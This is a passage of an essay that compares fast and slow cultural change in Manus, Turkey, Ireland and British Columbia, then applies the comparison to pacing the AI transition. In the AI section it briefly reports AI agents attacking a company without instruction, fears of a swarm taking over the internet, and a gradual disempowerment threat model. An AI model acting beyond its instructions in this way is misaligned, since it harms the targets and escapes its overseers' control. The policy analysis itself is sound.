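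These cases were picked because they separate speed from choice. They show that a fast change can be chosen and a slow one unchosen, but not how often the first goes well or the second goes badly. The evidence is also limited because researchers can return only to societies that still exist. If a fast change had scattered the islanders, no anthropologist could have gone back to their village to study how it turned out.

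### Manus, 1928 to 1953

Manus is the largest of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. In 1928 the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Reo Fortune lived there in Pere, a village built on stilts over a lagoon. Smith (2025), in *Paliau Movement*, describes the life they found. Each household kept the skull of a recently dead kinsman, whose ghost protected the family and punished its moral failings with illness. Families marked marriages with large ceremonial exchanges that left young couples in debt for years. Villages had little central authority, and the island's three main peoples were often at odds.

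During the war, the Japanese drove out the Australians who governed the islands, and the Americans then drove out the Japanese. Worsley (1957), in *Margaret Mead*, a hostile review of her work, says that about a million American troops passed through a base among some 13,000 to 14,000 islanders. The troops' supplies and generosity impressed the islanders, who found the Americans more democratic than the whites they had known before the war.

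In October 1946 Paliau Maloat, a former police sergeant from the nearby island of Baluan, came home and proposed what he called the New Way. He wanted the three peoples to live together in larger villages, men and women to be equals, and everyone to give up hereditary rank and the marriage exchanges. Many high-ranking elders opposed him, but Smith says he won over most others who heard him. According to Worsley, the movement soon had 5,000 people. They built villages on land, modelled on American army camps, and replaced competition with cooperative work.

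Mead returned in 1953 for a six-month restudy (National Academy of Sciences, 2024) and published *New Lives for Old* in 1956. Sandall, an admirer, quotes her as saying that the Manus had covered in 25 years what took mankind "many centuries". Most of the planned change took even less time, since Paliau had begun only seven years before her return. A forty-year-old in 1953 had been fifteen when she first came, so many people could compare the two ways of life from memory.

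According to the publisher's description on Book Gallery West's page for *New Lives for Old*, Mead's theory "favors rapid, over piecemeal, change". Worsley gives a more precise version of her conclusion, that people should move from one "whole pattern" of life to another to avoid maladjustment. The marriage exchanges show why this might be right. Young men were already leaving to earn wages before the war, but when they came home, their elders took the money for the exchanges. Because this part of the old pattern absorbed the gains from wage work, Paliau concluded that the islanders could not prosper unless they rejected the elders' authority as well.

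A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose a village wants to replace ten old customs with ten new ones, and each new custom clashes with every old one still in use. After *k* replacements,

number of clashes = *k*(10 − *k*).

There are 9 clashes after the first replacement, 25 halfway through, and none at the end. A village that replaces one custom a year has 165 clashes in total, counting each clash once for every year it lasts. Replacing one a month cuts the total to about 14, and replacing all ten on the same day cuts it to zero.

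In this model, faster change and bigger steps both help, contrary to Burke's advice. Burke worried about new customs that turn out badly, and Mead about new customs that don't fit the old ones. Both concerns are about the effects of speed rather than speed itself. How much Mead's concern matters depends on how many customs clash. If only three of the ten do, the village can replace those three together and take its time over the rest.

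Her evidence for the theory has serious weaknesses. Worsley complains that her account is sketchy and leaves readers to guess what a whole-pattern change is. He also points out that similar things happened in the Solomon Islands and elsewhere in Melanesia. A single society that changed quickly can't show that quick change is easier without a similar society that changed piecemeal to compare it with.

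He also objects that the change came from outside. Mead herself wrote that nothing in the Manus character would have produced a fundamental change without a change in the outside world. This limits what other societies can learn from Manus, since few will meet about seventy soldiers for every inhabitant. But it doesn't show that the islanders had no choice, because people can choose how to respond to events they didn't choose.

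It is more doubtful that they knew what they were choosing. Paliau claimed that Jesus had come to him in a dream, and many followers hoped that his reforms would bring sudden, effortless wealth. In February 1947 a man named Wapei prophesied that the dead would return within days with vast quantities of goods. Village after village stopped fishing and gardening to wait, and some people destroyed their possessions, even their canoes. After the prophecy failed twice, one of Wapei's brothers killed him, as Wapei had asked. The episode, which the islanders called the Noise, lasted less than three months.

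Smith says that Mead treated the Noise as an anomaly, although later research by her colleague Theodore Schwartz showed that such hopes ran through the whole movement and probably helped Paliau to lead it. *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith 2021), based on interviews from 1953 to 1995, openly disagrees with some of her writings. According to a review in Pacific Affairs, it faults her for failing to acknowledge how much these beliefs encouraged the movement. Worsley points out that even in Mead's own account, the fervour of those who took part in the Noise made it possible for the whole group to accept a new pattern. If so, the change was fast partly because people expected a miracle, and few planners could or should rely on that.

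The change was also less complete than Mead thought. The New Way had supposedly banished séances with the dead. But in 1953, while she was living in Pere, some villagers there and in nearby Bunai were collecting their ancestors' bones for new cemeteries, because messages from the dead had promised another transformation. They kept this secret from her, perhaps because they knew she would disapprove. Schwartz photographed a procession carrying the bones that December, the month Mead went home, but didn't learn what it meant until the following March.

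A visitor who sees new houses and a new council can easily overestimate how much a society has replaced. Schwartz (1980), in *Socialization As Cultural Communication*, says he was surprised on later visits to find more and more traditional practices that had seemed defunct. Manus people had adapted them to new needs. Certain ceremonies and curses had once regulated relations between clans and lineages, but older villagers now used them as sanctions on their educated children, who were earning salaries elsewhere in the country. In 1973 Paliau himself surprised Schwartz by dancing in full traditional dress.

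Schwartz warns that some revivals are spurious and that much of what looks old is recent. He could tell the difference only because Mead and Fortune had recorded the old customs in 1928. His judgment that the culture continues at a deep level is still an interpretation. Rhoda Metraux looked more systematically for hidden continuity among the Iatmul, another people of New Guinea, by asking them to make designs from coloured plastic chips. The generations made different kinds of design, but they built them in the same way, by adding matching or complementary pairs. Someone who counted only visible customs would have missed this connection.

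### Turkey's new alphabet

Until 1928 Turks wrote their language in a form of the Arabic script, which has few ways to write Turkish's eight vowels and so suited the language badly. Writers had discussed reform since the 1860s, and an economic congress in 1923 had turned down a proposal to adopt Latin letters. President Mustafa Kemal, who later took the surname Atatürk, presented a new Latin alphabet in an Istanbul park on 9 August 1928. The Grand National Assembly made it law on 1 November. Newspapers had to use it from 1 December and books from 1 January 1929, less than five months after he presented it.

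Kemal chose the speed deliberately. The journalist Falih Rıfkı Atay, who sat on the commission that designed the alphabet, recalled that its members had suggested a transition of five or fifteen years, during which newspapers would print both scripts. Kemal replied that it would happen in three months or not at all. He thought that as long as a newspaper kept even half a column in the old letters, everyone would read that half column.

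He applies the clash model to a single custom. A script is useful only if other people use it, so a long transition would have given readers of the old script more time to learn the new one but little reason to do so, and printers would have had to set everything twice. The haste also left opponents almost no time to organize, which made the reform harder to refuse.

Turkish censuses put literacy at about 11% in 1927, 20% in 1935 and about a third in 1950. The new letters probably helped, because a child who knows them can sound out nearly any Turkish word. But the government also opened schools and ran evening classes for adults, where more than a million people had earned certificates by the mid-1930s. With that much teaching, literacy would have risen under any alphabet. The censuses also don't show how much of the rise came from making the change quickly. A ten-year transition to the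 same letters might have had a similar result by 1950.

Low literacy also made the change much easier. Little more than a million of Turkey's 13.6 million people could read in 1927, so few had to relearn the skill. Most of the loss fell on people who weren't yet born. Those who learned to read after 1928 could not read two centuries of printed books, or their grandparents' letters and gravestones, unless they studied the old script separately. Older readers still could, and they often went on writing private notes in the old script. As in the fast town, the older generation kept its direct connections, and most of these were lost when that generation died.

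Much of this loss is reversible, though. An editor who knows both scripts can print an old novel in the new one. Publishers do this for famous books, but hardly anyone does it for family letters or village court records.

Turkey replaced its alphabet in a few months and much of its educated vocabulary over about three decades, but the slower change did more to separate readers from the old texts. From 1932 a state-backed language society worked to replace Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones, many of them newly coined. In the 1930s, people could read Kemal's six-day speech of 1927 once it was printed in Latin letters. By the 1960s, publishers were issuing versions in contemporary Turkish because young readers found the original vocabulary difficult.

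Kemal and his advisers knew what they were doing when they introduced the new Turkish alphabet, and the Assembly approved the law unanimously. But Turkey had only one legal party, women could not yet vote for the Assembly, and there was no referendum. Less than three months passed between the announcement and the law. The reform was therefore only partly a deliberate choice by the Turkish people, because those who decided on it were barely answerable to those it affected.

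The Turkish case therefore resembles that of the garrison made up of the town's own sons. Turks ran the schools and taught Turkish children in Turkish, so the culture continued by Patten's test, whatever the defects in how the government made its decision.

### From Irish to English

Ireland's shift from Irish to English was much slower, and no assembly voted for it. In 1851, when the census first asked about language, about 1.5 million people, or 23% of the population, said they spoke Irish, and some 320,000 of them spoke no English. By 1891 only 680,000 people, or about 14.5%, spoke Irish, and 38,000 of them spoke no English.

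The totals mix old people who learned Irish as children with young people who never did. To see when families stopped passing the language on, we need speakers' ages. Garret FitzGerald, then Ireland's prime minister, used them in a 1984 study to estimate the minimum share of each generation that grew up speaking Irish.

| Born in | Minimum share who spoke Irish | Compared with those born 30 years earlier |
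|---|---|---|
| 1771–81 | 45% | |
| 1801–11 | 41% | 91% as high |
| 1831–41 | 28% | 68% as high |
| 1861–71 | 13% | 46% as high |

The Great Famine, which began in 1845, killed about a million people and drove at least as many to emigrate within a few years. Deaths and emigration were heaviest among the rural poor of the west and south, where Irish was strongest. FitzGerald's figures suggest that the language was already in steep decline among children born before the Famine, and that the decline became faster afterwards. But they may exaggerate the earlier decline, because they depend on people who were still alive and in Ireland at later censuses, and Irish speakers born in the 1830s were more likely than English speakers to have died or left.

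The Famine also led parents to expect that their children would probably emigrate to cities such as Boston or Liverpool, where they would need English. Parents who spoke Irish to each other often spoke English to their children, and some gave teachers permission to punish children for speaking Irish. A child might wear a stick on a string, with a notch for each offence, and the teacher or parents would beat the child according to the number of notches.

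No one with authority to speak for the Irish decided that they should give up their language, but families' choices were hardly free. English was the language of the courts, the landlords and government jobs, and the state schools set up from 1831 taught in it. It was the sensible choice for parents who wanted their children to escape poverty. Each household that switched also left fewer people to speak Irish with, which made it easier for the next to switch. Kemal solved this problem by making everyone switch at once, but in Ireland nobody organized the families who might have preferred to keep Irish if enough of their neighbours did too.

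Ireland's shift from Irish to English was slow only when measured across the whole country. A family could switch in one generation, so that grandparents knew little English and their grandchildren knew little Irish. If a third of the remaining Irish-speaking families switched in each generation, the number of Irish speakers would fall by a third every 25 years or so. That would look gradual in a census, even though each family that switched did so quickly. The slow national pace therefore gave those families little of the benefit of slow change, such as time to learn and to pass things on.

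People noticed that fewer of them spoke Irish. Daniel O'Connell, the most popular Irish leader of the early nineteenth century and an Irish speaker, said in 1833 that he did not regret the language's gradual decline, because English was so much more useful. An organized response came only in 1893, when Douglas Hyde, Eoin MacNeill and others founded the Gaelic League to revive Irish. By then about six in seven people could not speak it. There had been plenty of time to react, but many people had not thought there was anything to correct.

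The later revival was slow and deliberate. After most of Ireland became independent in 1922, the new state made Irish its national language and required schools to teach it. In the Republic's 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, about 40% of those aged three or over, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside school. A century of official support has spread some knowledge of Irish without making it the ordinary language of most homes. Self-reported ability is also a weak measure of fluency, and the answers depend on how officials ask. The recorded number of Irish speakers rose by 16% between the censuses of 1871 and 1881, when officials moved the question to a more prominent place on the form.

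Whether Irish culture survived depends on which parts of it one counts. Patten treats the Irish as a partial case of a people who changed their language but remained distinct. They founded their own state after most of them had stopped speaking Irish, and they kept their religion, place names, music and memory of the past. But most of their descendants could no longer understand the songs and stories that depended on the language. They can read an Irish poem only in translation, which makes it a different poem, whereas an editor can restore an old Turkish book by changing its letters.

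### Community control and suicide in British Columbia

The last case compares communities that suffered a similar unchosen change but have regained different amounts of control. The First Nations of British Columbia are about 200 Indigenous communities, or bands, that speak many languages. For generations, Canadian governments outlawed their religious practices, suppressed their languages and took children from their parents. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), Chandler and Lalonde asked whether youth suicide was rarer in bands that had begun to take back control.

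Their hypothesis came from earlier interviews in which they and their colleagues asked young people how they could still be the same person despite how they had changed. Nearly all of about 200 ordinary adolescents gave a reason, but 84% of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents could not give one. Chandler and Lalonde think that people who can't connect themselves to their future selves stop caring about what happens to them. They expect the danger to be greatest when personal change is rapid, as in adolescence, and when the surrounding culture is too damaged to help. On this theory, speed does harm when people change faster than they can make sense of the change. But the inability to give a reason might result from despair rather than cause it.

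The theory concerns whether people can see themselves as continuous, not whether they or their society really are. Young people might lose any sense of connection to a culture that has survived, just as Hume's observers can miss a change.

To test the idea on whole communities, Chandler and Lalonde compared suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24 in bands with and without each of six markers. They used coroners' records for 1987 to 1992 and markers available in government data for all 196 bands.

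| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, with marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early action to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils attend a school the band runs | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The youth suicide rate was 137.5 per 100,000 in First Nations bands with none of the six markers and zero in bands with all of them. Over the same period, the rate for all young people in British Columbia was 24. Chandler and Lalonde call the markers signs of cultural continuity, but most of them measure a band's control over land and services, such as firefighting, rather than its preservation of old customs. The study therefore fits Patten's account of continuity better than Parfit's direct connections.

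Chandler and Lalonde stress that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides. But there were only 97 such deaths, and if they had fallen at random among bands of equal size, about 119 bands would have had none. The number of bands without deaths is therefore weak evidence that their risks differed. Differences between the 29 tribal councils to which the bands belong are better evidence. Six councils had no deaths, while chance would leave only about one if the councils were all the same size. They vary in size, which would explain some of the difference.

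The difference is strongest for self-government. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, and the published rate implies two suicides among them, compared with about 13 at the rate in other bands. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, although suicides often cluster within a community, which makes large gaps more likely. The absence of suicides in bands with all six markers is harder to interpret because those bands are only a subset of the self-governing ones, with fewer young people. If they had 400 young people, the average rate would imply about two suicides, and there would be roughly a one-in-nine chance of none.

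The rates may also be too high. Chandler and Lalonde calculated them over five years, but the records cover 1987 to 1992, a period they later described as six years. If the records cover all six years, every rate should be about a sixth lower, though the relative differences between bands would stay the same.

*Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, a later chapter by the same researchers, extended the work to 1993–2000, included adults, and added two markers: whether women held most seats on the band council, and whether the band controlled child and family services. Suicide was again rarer where each marker was present, and no one died by suicide in bands with all eight. Because the later years were a new set of deaths, this is better evidence than a second analysis of the old ones. But the same team did both studies, largely with the same markers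 and communities.

Chandler and Lalonde say in the chapter that more than 90% of youth suicides in the first period occurred in fewer than 10% of bands, which cannot be right as it stands. By their original count, 85 bands had at least one of the 97 deaths, so the 19 worst-affected bands could have had at most 31 of them, or about a third.

Chandler and Lalonde also checked other explanations. A combined measure of poverty, based on factors such as unemployment, crowding and education, correlated only weakly with suicide (0.11), and the correlation was not statistically significant. The difference between urban, rural and remote bands was not significant either. But almost all the bands were poor and the measures were rough, so these checks can't rule out that poverty contributed. The checks also don't address reverse causation. A band with less violence, grief and addiction may find it easier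 to run a school or negotiate with the government, in which case fewer suicides and more control would both result from the community's better condition. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that some unknown third factor might explain the link.

Evidence about language concerns a community's direct connection to its past rather than its control over its affairs. Wise Practices (2018), a literature review, quotes a related study in which suicide rates were six times as high in bands where fewer than half the members reported conversational knowledge, apparently of their own language. This too is a correlation, and communities that keep their language may differ in other ways. But if both findings hold, young people do better where their community has more control over its affairs and where more of its past is still in use.

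A community can regain control of its school much faster than it can revive its language. A band may take over its school within a few years of signing an agreement. If only its oldest members still speak the language, it has perhaps a decade or two to train teachers before the last fluent speakers die, and children need most of their childhood to learn it well. Delay would make the language harder to recover, so the band has good reason to hurry.

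## A fast but deliberate AI transition

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over a large share of the work people now do, the decisions they make and the culture they produce. People could choose this transition even if it takes only a decade or two, as the fast town chose its year of change. But billions of people can't meet and decide together as a town can, and many of those who build AI say that nobody yet has the means to set the transition's pace.

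In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, where the frontier means the most capable AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

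### Who decides, and with what power to stop

For the transition to be deliberate, the people who decide on it must answer to the people it affects. Company executives answer mainly to shareholders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Governments answer to their own citizens, but AI built in the United States or China will also change life in Kenya and Peru, whose people have no say in either government. A fully deliberate transition would therefore need either an agreement among many countries or a real chance for each country to refuse the changes at home while others go ahead.

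Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the 70 public comments that signatories had left by 28 July. One signatory, an anonymous Anthropic employee, writes that many politicians still suspect that talk of AI's capabilities is marketing. Even full disclosure would leave large gaps, because the companies don't know everything themselves. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google writes that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Great hopes can mislead people as much as secrecy can, as they did on Manus, where many followers of the New Way expected effortless wealth.

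Someone must also be able to stop the change. The US government can delay or suspend a single model. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of one of its own after officials assessed it. Slowing every company at once is much harder, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

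Suppose two companies each gain 3 units if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 unit instead of 3. The resulting pace comes from private choices, like those Irish families made about language, and nobody has chosen it for society as a whole.

Governments could choose a fast transition by default. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Because he answers to American voters, his refusal is more than a private choice. But a decision to win the AI race doesn't settle what kind of society to have afterward.

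Suppose the world has dealt with all these problems, and after five years of debate voters in every country agree to let AI take over most paid work, research and administration within ten years, while keeping the power to halt it. On a constitutive view that counts calendar speed, the vote makes no difference, and their societies survive less well than if the same changes had taken a century. An instrumentalist would think the vote answers the worry about consent, at least for the adults, but would still ask whether ten years is long enough for people to find new livelihoods and catch mistakes.

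Patten's account depends on who brings up the children. If a foreign company's AI tutors taught most of them, the tutors would be much like the outside teachers who took over the town's school. If local teachers chose and directed the tutors, the tutors might be no more of a threat than textbooks.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier course.

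MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. The speed-up cancelled out in the same way for the generational limit. But thinking, learning and talking don't speed up with technology, so for the people involved, faster change is like being slowed down. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the century's changes while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

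If technology changes *k* times as fast as before and some other process runs *j* times as fast, then change relative to that process speeds up by a factor of *k*/*j*. In the table *k* is 10, and the values of *j* are guesses.

| Process | Time it takes now | Speed-up from AI (*j*) | Change while it lasts, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and analysing a country's statistics | 1 year | 10 | 1, as before |
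| Drafting and passing a law | 2 years | 4 | 5, up from 2 |
| Waiting for the next election | 4 years | 1 | 40, up from 4 |
| Bringing up a child | 18 years | 1 | 180, up from 18 |

Some of these delays exist only because of rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US drug regulator met about a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice. A legislature could shorten such a period, or hold elections every year, but nobody can raise a child in two years.

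Trust and public discussion fall in between. AI could summarize the arguments for voters and translate between them, but people come to trust an institution partly by seeing how it behaves in bad times, which can't be scheduled. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

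The argument about generations depends most on how much has changed since childhood. Suppose a society would ordinarily lose half of its practices in a century. If it loses half in ten years and then returns to its old pace, a 25-year generation that includes the fast decade keeps about 45%, just under the limit of half. If the fast pace continues for all 25 years, it keeps 18%. But a family can keep holding a harvest supper while machines redesign tractors, so practices need not change as fast as technology does.

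MacAskill and Moorhouse think this acceleration is likely because AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. The effect measured so far is much smaller and covers only AI itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about speed for an instrumental reason, which is that human decisions would not keep up. They don't claim that a compressed century would be worse than an ordinary one.

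### Reasons for slowing down

A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The AI Safety Newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatories. The EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* quotes the letter's conditions for lifting the ban, which are broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition concerns speed, so the signatories' stated objection would no longer apply if scientists and the public were satisfied next year.

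In September, two months after the July letter, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

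These are some of the reasons that Amodei and the letter's signatories gave.

| Who | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Instrumental (correction) |
| Amodei | "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" | Instrumental (correction) |
| Amodei | "society must have a say in how this technology is used" | Instrumental (consent) |
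| Nate Kratzer, Meta | time to "deal with the economic and cultural shocks" | Instrumental (adaptation) |
| Shantanu Jain, OpenAI | better "for the future to not arrive all at once" | Instrumental, though it sounds constitutive |
| Eider Oliveira, Google | "preserving humanity values and goals" | About continuity, but through control |

Jain explains that society needs time to develop laws and institutions for governing AI, though his phrase alone could mean that a future arriving all at once would not be ours. Oliveira comes closest to worrying about continuity, but he asks for people to stay in control. None of the 70 comments treats slowness as valuable in itself. This is weak evidence against the constitutive view, since people who petition a government to prevent disasters have little reason to mention that view. The signatories also made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI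 and Google DeepMind, by a count that thezvi quotes.

Amodei also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how powerful ones go wrong, so there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. He now thinks that a year or two of delay, spent on making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. In this argument, the speed of the transition matters only because it affects how much time there is for that work.

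He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Alberto reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports Musk's remark that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave voters knowing less and increase the step size, because the public would meet several years of progress on the day a company released it. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI similarly warns in his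 comment on the letter that rules for public models alone may slow access without slowing the frontier.

### Fourteen days

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, and his belief that companies can build AI safely.

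Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 and said it might lengthen the wait. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

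Suppose a company needs each model to build the next and would otherwise finish one every 120 days. A 14-day wait between models lengthens the cycle to 134 days and slows progress by about 10%, while a 90-day wait slows it by 43%. If AI cut the cycle itself to 14 days, the 14-day wait would halve the speed. The company could never finish more than 26 models a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however good AI became. A waiting period therefore has little effect at first and a greater effect as progress accelerates.

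Critics and supporters can both have a point. Amodei says even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. On the figures above he is right, since a company could go from three models a year to 26. The rule also limits the number of steps but not their size. Fourteen days may be long enough for engineers to find a fault, but it is far too short for a parliamentary debate.

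Other replies concern the power to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The only federal bill it had backed was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the access companies have given evaluators but says it is less than they promised. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. So by the end of 2026, companies had begun to limit themselves, but they could still change their minds, and nobody had the power to limit all of them.

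### The case for going fast

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can make a civilization more likely to avoid existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Their simplest reason is that some stages of technology are dangerous for as long as they last. If a civilization runs a 1% risk of destroying itself in each year of such a stage, its chance of getting through is about 61% if the stage lasts 50 years and 90% if it lasts 10.

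They also argue that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. Giving up some consumption hurts richer people less, and they have a better future to lose. In their model, technology adds to the yearly risk, and society can reduce the risk by giving up consumption. Under the best policy, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

The argument depends on what causes the danger. Suppose a civilization has *N* dangerous steps to get through, takes *g* of them a year, and runs a yearly risk of *cg*^*z*. While the risks are small,

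total risk ≈ (*N*/*g*) × *cg*^*z* = *cNg*^(*z* − 1).

If *z* is 0, the risk comes from time spent at a dangerous stage, so doubling the speed halves the risk. If *z* is 1, each step carries a fixed risk, so speed makes no difference. If *z* is above 1, because people make more mistakes when they hurry, going faster increases the risk. Nuclear arsenals look like the first case, since they threaten everyone each year that they exist. Amodei's fears about self-improving AI fit the third.

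The case for speed also depends on someone making the sacrifices for safety. If policy follows technology with a long delay, faster growth widens the gap between a civilization's technology and its precautions. So the case is strongest where institutions respond quickly, and the table of relative speeds gives reason to doubt that they will. AI could also speed up dangerous inventions more than protective ones, or the reverse.

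The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on someone who will otherwise die. In a simple version of his model, people can expect to live about 40 more years on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult. Developing it would then raise their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe were above 97%.

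Choosing when to go ahead is harder. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year, and a year's delay means they die without the treatment. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile by this reckoning if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might well cut it that much each year for a while. Bostrom thinks this research would progress fastest once researchers had the system itself to study, so under many assumptions he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. Amodei gave much the same reason for rejecting a pause in 2023.

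Anyone who also counts future generations would accept longer delays, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a delay. Neither argument for speed is about the kind of continuity that matters for the town. Bostrom's patients could live for a thousand years in a society that had nothing to do with their old one, just as the islanders did well in 20 other countries. Still, extinction would end every society, so anyone who defends going slowly has to show that it doesn't make extinction more likely.

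### What a fast transition would have to keep

The views ask for very different things.

| View | What a fast transition would need |
|---|---|
| Calendar speed is part of continuity | Nothing would be enough except more years |
| Generations must share enough | Children still learn about half of what their parents practise |
| Some traditions must be old | Part of life left alone, and an end to the rapid change |
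| Members must control upbringing | Parents and local teachers decide what AI teaches |
| Speed matters through adaptation | Incomes during the change, so that families and communities can stay together |
| Speed matters through correction | Independent monitoring, trials in a few places, and people who can still do the work |
| Speed matters through consent | A decision beforehand on the whole change, and a later chance for the young to revise it |

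On every view except the strict one in the first row, AI research could go at any speed as long as its effects on families, schools and courts came slowly enough. A country could let AI design its medicines this year and still have people decide its court cases and teach its six-year-olds for another generation. But the research and its effects are hard to separate. If AI takes over most paid work, parents will have less reason to teach their children their trades, and laws about schools would not change that.

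The power to stop must also last long after the vote that creates it, and writers on gradual disempowerment doubt that it would. A country that hands medicine to AI can reverse the decision only while it still has doctors who can teach. If it stops training doctors and each works for 40 years, the last will retire 40 years later, but most will have forgotten much of what they knew long before then if they no longer treat patients. Training a few hundred a year, and giving them real patients, would keep the decision reversible at a small cost.

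## A slow but unchosen AI transition

A country could lose all its doctors to AI over 40 years without anyone proposing it. Hospitals could each buy a system that diagnoses well, insurers could each favour the hospitals that use it, and students could each choose a career with better prospects.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its whole civilization in this way. They assume that AI improves without sudden jumps and that no AI system plots to seize power. By "gradual" they mean mainly that the steps are small, so the process needn't take long. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, most probably between 2030 and 2040. The same process could also take a century, and this slower version tests whether time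 alone protects a society.

### Losing control without anyone taking it

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, and these systems need people in order to work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

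Consumer spending makes up around 70% of output in the United States, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, that money by default stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people the more complex ones, but AI could take over those too. This can happen without any firm wanting it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than competitors that don't.

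The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer, perhaps through government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

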